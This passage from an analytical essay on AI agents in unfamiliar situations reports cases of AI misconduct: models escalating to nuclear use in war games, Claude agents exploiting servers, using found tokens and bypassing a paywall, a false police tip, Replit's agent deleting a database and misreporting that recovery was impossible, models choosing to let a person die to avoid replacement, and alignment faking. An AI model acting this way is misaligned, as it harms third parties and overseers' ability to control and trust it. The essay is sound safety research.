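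Copying between agents also limits what error-incoherence can predict about groups. An error that each agent makes on one run in twenty will usually affect one agent at a time if they work separately, but it can spread to most of the group if they copy one another.

### Simulated military crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) let language models control eight fictional nations, whose options ranged from waiting or negotiating to launching nuclear weapons. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A base version of GPT-4 was the most violent of the five.

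Newer models have not been consistently more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered, however badly it was losing.

These results show that describing a task as high-stakes doesn't reliably make a model choose the mildest action. They are weaker evidence about how models act in unfamiliar situations. A simulated nuclear crisis resembles the novels, histories and strategy games in a model's training text, many of which involve escalation, whereas a real one would be unlike almost anything the model has dealt with. The models may therefore have been continuing a familiar kind of story, but neither study measured whether they were. Surrender is also not obviously the cautious choice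 for a nation under attack, so its absence is weaker evidence of incaution than the use of nuclear weapons.

### When agents stop, act erratically or cheat

The clearest cases of stopping came when agents had precise instructions to quit or when their tools blocked their requests outright. When the signal to stop was less explicit, such as an incomplete table or a second Bitcoin address, agents often made an assumption and continued. Erratic results were most common in long attempts at hard problems, and competent cheating appeared where agents could pass a check without doing the work.

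These categories overlap, and how a failure is classified can depend on whether one measures results across many runs or reads individual runs. If an agent cheats in one run out of ten, its final results alone might make it look erratic, while the transcript of that run might show it deliberately searching for the answer file.

None of the tests found an agent falling back on one fixed action as situations became less familiar, but none was designed to detect it. A test for this, like those Kang and colleagues ran on classifiers, would have to make the same task less familiar in steps, for instance by replacing well-known tools with invented ones, and record how the agent's actions changed. It would also have to keep the difficulty constant, since otherwise an agent might stop more often just because the task had become harder.

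### Whether agents recognise a test

Agents may behave differently when they realise they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 83%, compared with 92% for people, and newer models may well be better. These results make this concern serious, although a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one during a task or act on it.

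If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the failure rates in these studies are underestimates. But a model might also take more risks because it thinks nothing is real, which could make the rates too high. Another model simulates ToolEmu's bank accounts, war games are openly presented as games, and participants in cybersecurity exercises are encouraged to get around obstacles.

A model's ability to recognize tests also matters for studying how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised work as an important kind of distribution shift. If a model can tell a test from real use, no test, however strange its contents, includes the shift that occurs when the model concludes that nobody is checking. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes it harder for a model to have learned the answers, but it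 doesn't prevent the model from noticing that the situation looks artificial.

This problem affects comparisons within a test less than it affects absolute rates. The two tasks in an AgentAbstain pair should look about equally artificial, so a model that acts correctly on one and wrongly on the other has probably missed the detail that separates them. Comparing the three prompts in the ToolEmu experiment is less reliable, because an agent could take detailed instructions about when to quit as a sign that someone is testing its safety. That could account for part of the 0.40 gain.

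## Incidents in live use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Most of the cases come from evaluations run on the live internet, so the models' requests reached real servers and, in one case, a police department.

Anthropic found the cases by reviewing transcripts, the step-by-step records of its models' work, according to Park's summary in Korean, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026). The review began in July 2026 with cybersecurity evaluations that should have had no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected. Models including Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful, had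 gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company then reviewed evaluations that were meant to have internet access, found nothing as serious, and widened its search to milder cases.

Evaluations are useful for finding rare behaviour because Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times. If an agent does something in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 2,000 runs is $1-0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%. A user who runs the task once has a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

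### Working around a restriction

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several of the cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and discovered a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly.

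During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 also obtained a token from a state agency's dashboard and took data without paying the usual fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) appears to describe the same case. The data were total vote counts in Georgia, and an old version of the agency's website gave tokens to visitors. Nobody had asked the model to request one. In milder cases, several models used link-shortening services to get around their browsing tool's limit on URL length.

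Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the report as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The models' actions were competent but not cautious. They depended closely on what the models found, so they look nothing like the reversion that Kang and colleagues measured in image classifiers.

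The report describes the form that failures took, not how often models failed, so it doesn't show that agents usually work around restrictions. If models met a restriction in 10,000 runs, stopped in 9,990 and worked around it in 10, a search for unintended actions would find only the 10 workarounds, because the company wants its models to stop. The report is therefore compatible with the experiments of Kaynar and colleagues, in which agents tended to report failure when a tool refused a request.

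Anthropic's report, as Park summarizes it, suggests that the behavior may have come from imperfect reinforcement learning environments. If one of them rewards a workaround, the model can learn that workarounds succeed and use them elsewhere. If training did reward workarounds, the goal was already wrong during training, so this failure, unlike the one in CoinRun, would not count as goal misgeneralization. Training records would be needed to determine which kind of failure it was.

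The models might also have thought that the websites were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic examined this possibility for the more serious cybersecurity incidents. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. But in some of the original incidents, models had tried to stop the task.

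The company considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are milder, but they weaken that claim, because the model that ran commands on the university's server was only trying to complete a scientific analysis.

Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the failures by stating each task's targets, permitted actions and network limits. That fits the ToolEmu experiment, in which precise instructions made agents quit more often. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and on classifiers that monitor agents' actions.

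### A false tip to the police

Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, which included a form for tips. The model wrote in the form that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

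Submitting the false tip was not a workaround, because nothing had blocked the model. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Leaving the name and contact fields empty was consistent with those rules. The model had to judge for itself whether a false tip could do harm, and it went ahead despite the seriousness of the subject.

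Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. The wording supports this reading, since a reference to "the description" is typical of such tips but made no sense on this page. The tip resembles the answers language models invent when they lack a fact, which fit the question but have no basis. An invented answer in a chat does harm only if someone relies on it, but this one went directly into the website's tip records.

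The consequences were small because the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic discovered the run 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police in October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The agent came from Replit, a company whose users build software by describing what they want. The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had been working with the agent for nine days on an application for business contacts and had told it to freeze the code.

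The instruction in this case was clear, whereas the police tip exposed a gap in the instructions. Lemkin said the agent afterwards fabricated reports and user data and falsely claimed that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). His screenshots show the agent writing that it had "panicked". A language model generates an explanation of its behaviour in the same way as any other text, so this word is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent may have lost track of the freeze or failed to connect the freeze with the command it was about to run.

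The agent's false claim that it couldn't undo the deletion could have done more harm than the deletion itself. The Stack points out that Lemkin seemed to believe the claim, although Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. A rollback feature limits the damage even when an agent isn't cautious, but only if the user knows about it and doesn't rely on the agent's claim that the data are gone.

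### Driverless cars that stop

Engineers can decide in advance what a driverless car should do when it is unsure. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, which added to the congestion.

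The Associated Press's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars that stopped abruptly and failed to cross. Other cars stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

Such a system can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to get an answer. If 19 requests arrived each minute, there would be hardly any backlog. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

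The harm from stopping also depends on how many cars stop at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Axios warned in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that after an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency responders.

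Waymo had deliberately introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, so the cars' caution is not evidence of reversion. Waymo hasn't explained what triggers a request, so a trained network may still influence when one is sent. When the company suspended service, it directed the cars to pull over and park. This is a better fallback than stopping in the road, but it is harder because the car has to find a suitable place and reach it safely.

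Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. But a car can also be too decisive, and might drive into a construction closure that it failed to recognise. If the same car also hesitated too long at dark traffic lights, making it more or less cautious in general could not fix both problems.

Developers are now adding similar stops to language model agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that the tooling blocked all the cases in the October report when Anthropic tested it on them, though success on known cases is weak evidence that it would block new ones.

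These stops could cause the same problem as Waymo's, because a fault affecting many agents at once could produce more alerts than people can handle.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports seldom count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's first review, quoted in Willison (2026), is an exception. The company identified six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500, as part of the three cybersecurity incidents. Four of the six affected the same organisation.

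The rate was far higher in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five.

Much of this difference probably comes from how often the models had an opportunity to do harm. Most of the 141,006 runs presumably had no working internet connection, so the models could not have affected anyone outside the test. The institute, by contrast, had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally available models were off. A useful failure rate would include only runs in which the agent could have done harm, but even then, a rate from cybersecurity tests wouldn't apply to an agent that books flights.

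Failures also become known only if someone discovers and discloses them. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. Bot Mutiny mentions a test in May in which Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites. Google disclosed this only after a newspaper approached it. According to Google, the model stopped each time, so cases where an agent eventually stops can go unreported too.

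Striking failures attract more attention than minor ones, and later accounts can introduce errors. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reproduces a news report that presents the deletion as a claim by the user, Lemkin. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), in another public register, states the deletion as fact and refers to permanent data loss, although Replit apparently recovered the data. Including both entries in a tally would also count the same event twice.

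None of these reports measures how unfamiliar the situation was to the system. Even if researchers could label every incident as familiar or unfamiliar, they would still need to know how common unfamiliar situations are among all runs. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{incident}\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{incident}\mid\text{familiar})}=\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid\text{incident})\,/\,P(\text{familiar}\mid\text{incident})}{P(\text{unfamiliar})\,/\,P(\text{familiar})}$$

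Suppose 30 of 40 incidents happened in unfamiliar situations. If three quarters of all runs were also in unfamiliar situations, incidents were equally likely in both kinds of situation. If only a tenth of runs were, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar situations was 3 to 1 among incidents but 1 to 9 among all runs, so incidents were 27 times as likely in unfamiliar situations. We can't tell from the incidents alone which share of runs is closer to the truth. A power cut across a third of a city is rare, but agents encounter databases, web forms and error messages all the time.

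## Whether the findings extend to high-stakes choices that no test has reproduced

None of the agents in these tests and incidents had a realistic chance to take control away from the people overseeing them. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why no test can safely offer one. He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance to succeed at rogue behaviour, such as sabotaging its developers or seizing power. Developers can learn how an AI responds to such an input only by risking that it goes rogue and succeeds, and after a full loss of control they couldn't correct the mistake and try again.

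Developers therefore have to train and test on safe inputs and rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. And an AI only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. But safe inputs become scarcer as AI becomes more capable. If an AI were good enough at manipulating people, even a long conversation with it might not be a safe test.

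### The argument that unfamiliarity makes agents safe

The experiments on reversion suggest a reassuring argument:

1. A real opportunity to seize control is far from an agent's training data.
2. Far from its training data, a network reverts to its default.
3. The default is safe.

If all three premises are true, the agent will act safely when the opportunity comes. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. If a premise is false, the agent may still act safely for another reason, such as training that has made it reliably honest, but its unfamiliarity with the situation offers no protection.

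### Whether a real opportunity would be unfamiliar

Fine-tuning can't include real opportunities to seize control, for the same reason that tests can't. But pretraining text is full of coups, frauds and escapes, and of stories about AIs that turn on their makers. An agent whose fine-tuning doesn't cover a situation might fall back on what it learned from this text, and the AIs in these stories seldom ask for help. This may be why a base model was the most violent in the simulated military crises.

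A real opportunity could also consist of ordinary details, such as a password in a settings file, a log that nobody reads and a server that accepts commands. The danger might depend on a single fact, such as whether the server is a practice copy or controls something real. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably rate the two cases about the same, as it would the paired tasks in AgentAbstain.

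Whether a model reverts to its baseline may depend on why an input is unfamiliar. If the model can't extract any useful information from the input, it may behave more and more like its baseline, as Kang and colleagues' classifiers did with noisy photographs. If it can extract the information but the features are more extreme than any in training, it may keep doing what it did at the edge of its training data. Suppose an agent has only ever handled payments of up to \$10,000 and then gains access to an account with \$10 billion. It can read the number, so on this view it would probably treat the account like any other large one. This is a guess, and it needs experiments to support it.

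If the guess is right, reversion would offer little protection against a deliberate attempt to seize control. An agent has to extract a lot of information from a situation to recognise and exploit an opportunity in it. The inputs that make a network revert are mostly those that no longer contain that information. A real opportunity may have new consequences even though its details are familiar, and Kang and colleagues' explanation of reversion applies only when the details are unfamiliar.

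### From one output to a whole plan

Kang and colleagues measured one output for each input. A plan consists of many outputs, and each depends on what came before. If $x$ is the task and $h_t$ is the record of the agent's earlier actions and their results, the probability that the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$, given those results, is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(a_t\mid x,h_t)$$

Even weak caution can be effective over a long plan, because the probabilities of continuing at each step multiply. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of stopping at each step, it will complete a 50-step plan only 7.7% of the time.

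The chances of stopping at each step are unlikely to be independent, however, because the agent's own actions become part of its next input. Once it has written a plan and carried out five steps, the record looks like that of any half-finished task, and the most familiar continuation is the sixth step. If only the first step were strange enough to give the agent a 5% chance of stopping, it would complete the plan 95% of the time.

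Developers also have good reasons to keep each step familiar to the model. A harness is the program that supplies a language model's inputs and carries out its actions. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue that a good harness makes each call to the model resemble its training, so that what the model has learned carries over to longer tasks and new subjects. An agent in such a harness could work on an unprecedented task without the model ever receiving an unfamiliar input. That is useful for ordinary work, but in harmful tasks it would also remove the unfamiliar inputs that trigger reversion.

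### What an agent trained to finish tasks does by default

Even complete reversion to the default would help only if the default were safe. Suppose an agent's training runs average 50 actions and each run ends with a single decision to stop, so stopping makes up 2% of its actions. If the agent reverted completely and ignored its situation, it would have a 2% chance of stopping at each step and would otherwise carry on with something common, such as running a command or opening a file.

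Fine-tuning can give a model a better default response to unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues showed when they taught a model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. The equivalent for agents would be examples in which an agent recognises a chance to seize control and declines it, but developers can only simulate these. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might not be enough, because such a chance can arise without anyone making a harmful request.

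Reinforcement learning could also make caution rarer without anyone intending it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a very simple policy, a table of action probabilities. The researchers gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality, but they rewarded actions only for their quality. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

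The paper analyses these changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If a share $p$ of an agent's runs have the trait, with an average reward of $r_1$, and the rest have an average reward of $r_0$, the covariance is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_1-r_0)$$

Suppose an agent asks for help in 20% of its runs. Those runs receive an average reward of 0.3 because some tasks remain unfinished, while the others average 0.5. The covariance between asking for help and reward is $0.2\times0.8\times(-0.2)=-0.032$, so training makes asking for help rarer even though nobody penalised it directly. If a developer rewarded justified requests enough to raise the average for runs with requests above 0.5, the same process would make requests more common.

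### The argument that erratic behaviour leads to disaster

The opposite argument is that an agent with powerful tools could cause a disaster in an unfamiliar, high-stakes situation. There is evidence that networks can give confident but arbitrary outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and such an agent turns its outputs into actions.

This is a weak account of how an agent might seize control, because an agent that makes random errors will seldom complete a long plan. If a plan has 100 steps, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do far better, but its behaviour as a whole would no longer be erratic. Hägele and colleagues rely on a similar contrast between inconsistent errors and steady pursuit of a goal when they predict that AI failures will resemble industrial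 accidents.

The argument is much stronger for accidents, since one irreversible step, such as deleting a backup or switching off a safety system at the wrong moment, may be enough to cause serious harm. If one action in 10,000 does serious harm, a group of agents that takes 50,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of doing such harm at least once.

Deception lies between these cases. An agent can make a false statement to an overseer in a single output, as Replit's agent did when it wrongly said the deletion couldn't be undone. But keeping an overseer deceived for weeks takes many consistent statements, and an erratic agent would probably soon contradict itself.

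### Strategies that carry over intact

An agent might instead keep its skills in the new situation and apply a strategy that worked in training, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. For language models, one candidate is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to produce whatever its grader will score highly instead of doing the intended task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning is the main cause. Under almost any reward function, a model can reliably earn a high reward by keeping track of what its grader scores highly.

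To test this, researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect may be specific to o3's training.

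The variety of training may matter as much as its length. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

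A simple count shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model trains on a million tasks. A habit that works in only one environment can earn reward on up to 100,000 of them if they come from 10 environments, but on only 100 if they come from 10,000. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward on all of them in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which even a very rare reward-seeking strategy comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

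This complicates the usual remedy for unfamiliar inputs, more varied training. Placing the coin at random in a few levels helped the CoinRun agent because the reward in those levels was correct. If many environments reward cheating or guesswork, adding more of them could strengthen a general habit of looking for what the grader will accept. Likewise, a habit of checking before irreversible actions could spread widely if most environments rewarded it.

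The model's starting point also affects which strategy wins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits that are already common have an advantage. One reason is the factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance, which is about 0.01 for a trait present in 1% of runs and 0.25 for one present in half of them. For the same advantage in reward, the more common trait therefore spreads about 25 times as fast at first. Pretraining could thus influence what an agent does in a new situation even after extensive reinforcement learning.

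Skills may carry over less completely than strategies do. Zhang and Khattab think leading transformers are still poor at combining familiar lessons to solve new problems, which a plan to seize control would probably require. They also argue that a suitable harness can supply much of this ability, so the weakness may not last.

### Behaviour in strange conditions

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in ordinary conditions is weak evidence about what an AI would do in extreme ones. An AI that deeply wants to help and one whose stranger drives happen to produce helpful behaviour would act alike most of the time. They compare this with human evolution, in which behaviour that spread our ancestors' genes under ancient conditions stopped doing so once people invented birth control.

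Researchers look at edge cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4 left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. In Anthropic's hypothetical scenario, nine of ten models chose to let a person die to avoid being replaced or changed, or at least acted out that choice.

These cases count against the idea that language models fall back on a simple default in strange conditions, because the behaviour was elaborate and closely fitted to the situation. They are weaker evidence about the models' underlying drives, because researchers had searched for bad behaviour, and a list of failures leaves out the strange situations in which models behaved well. Anthropic also reported that the released version of Claude Opus 4 was roughly in line with other models on similar tests. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against assuming that lessons from current models will apply to superintelligence.

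Chatbots have encouraged the delusions of people with psychosis, although the same models readily explain that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a model might lose access to this knowledge six hours into a conversation, or that it might be pursuing something other than the person's good, such as a certain kind of user satisfaction. Only the first of these would be a failure caused by distance from the training data, since such long conversations are unusual. In either case, a model's answer about what it would do in a crisis is poor evidence of how it would behave.

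### How training on safe inputs changes behaviour elsewhere

One group of researchers tested whether training a model on some prompts changes its behaviour on others when two patterns of behaviour fit the training equally well. They used two sets of prompts. On the first set, following the instruction gave the same result as following a simpler rule, and on the second it gave a different result. They started with ordinary chat models, mostly a large Qwen model, that followed instructions on both sets. They then trained each model on the first set and tested it on the second.

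In one experiment, every training prompt had a tag that requested English, and the model answered in English. When the tag later requested Spanish, the model still answered in English. In another, the model learned from prompts that asked for correct solutions to maths problems, and afterwards it solved such problems correctly even when told to make a mistake. The researchers counted a change in behaviour only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, so these models had kept most of their general ability.

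Training on another model's answers caused such changes most often, but reinforcement learning and training on the model's own answers sometimes caused them too. Adding unrelated examples of instruction-following didn't prevent the changes, even when those examples made up 90% of the data. Larger models changed more readily than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers.

Small details could reverse the result. A model trained with Spanish tags still switched to English when the tag specified English. A model trained to mention elephants mentioned cats when asked, but one trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when asked for animals. The researchers doubt that any short theory could predict all these outcomes.

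Varied training made the change less likely. When the tags requested English, French or German at random, the model learned to use them and later followed a request for Spanish. A possible explanation is that if an instruction never varies, a model can ignore it without increasing its training errors. For example, if a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example, the weight $w_2$ has no effect on the errors. A penalty on large weights will then shrink $w_2$ to zero, and the model will ignore $x_2$ even when it matters. As in reversion, the model repeats what was constant in training, but here it ignores only one part of the input and handles the rest competently. The explanation is incomplete, because the training left most of the models' other unused abilities largely intact.

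These results give some reason for hope about the hardest case, an agent that behaves well under supervision but would misbehave without it. Further training under supervision might remove that difference in behaviour. But the same process could also remove good behaviour that depends on a rare signal. For example, an agent that never received an order to stop during a long stretch of training might become less likely to obey one.

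The changes were especially common when the training and test prompts differed only in the value of a flag, such as a 0 that became a 1. A real opportunity to seize control would probably differ from training in less obvious ways. Other experiments suggest that it is hard to predict how broadly a model will apply what it learns in training. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* reports that fine-tuning on a very narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour broadly and sometimes harmfully. But *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes how a consistent pattern in the training data, such as a fixed system prompt, can instead make a behaviour depend on that pattern.

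### Models that reason about their own training

Carlsmith divides the problem of dangerous inputs into four steps. First, developers should make an AI follow instructions on safe inputs. Second, they should ensure that it isn't faking this good behaviour. Third, they should study how its behaviour carries over between safe inputs until they can justifiably expect it to follow instructions on dangerous ones. For example, they could train an agent on small simulated payments and test it on large ones, which would be a comparable change in stakes without the danger. Fourth, their instructions should rule out rogue behaviour.

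Faking would undermine this approach, because an agent could behave well in every safe test to get its developers to trust it with more power. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions might reinforce similar behaviour in future models, even in ordinary tests that didn't mention training. Such faking requires the ability to reason this way. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared, but a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to keep training from changing them.

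If an honest model and a faking one would each pass a test 99% of the time, a pass gives developers no evidence about which kind they have. More tests of the same sort wouldn't help. Carlsmith hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal reasoning will provide some of that evidence, but he thinks the more ambitious tools are still very far from giving developers high confidence that they haven't missed something important.
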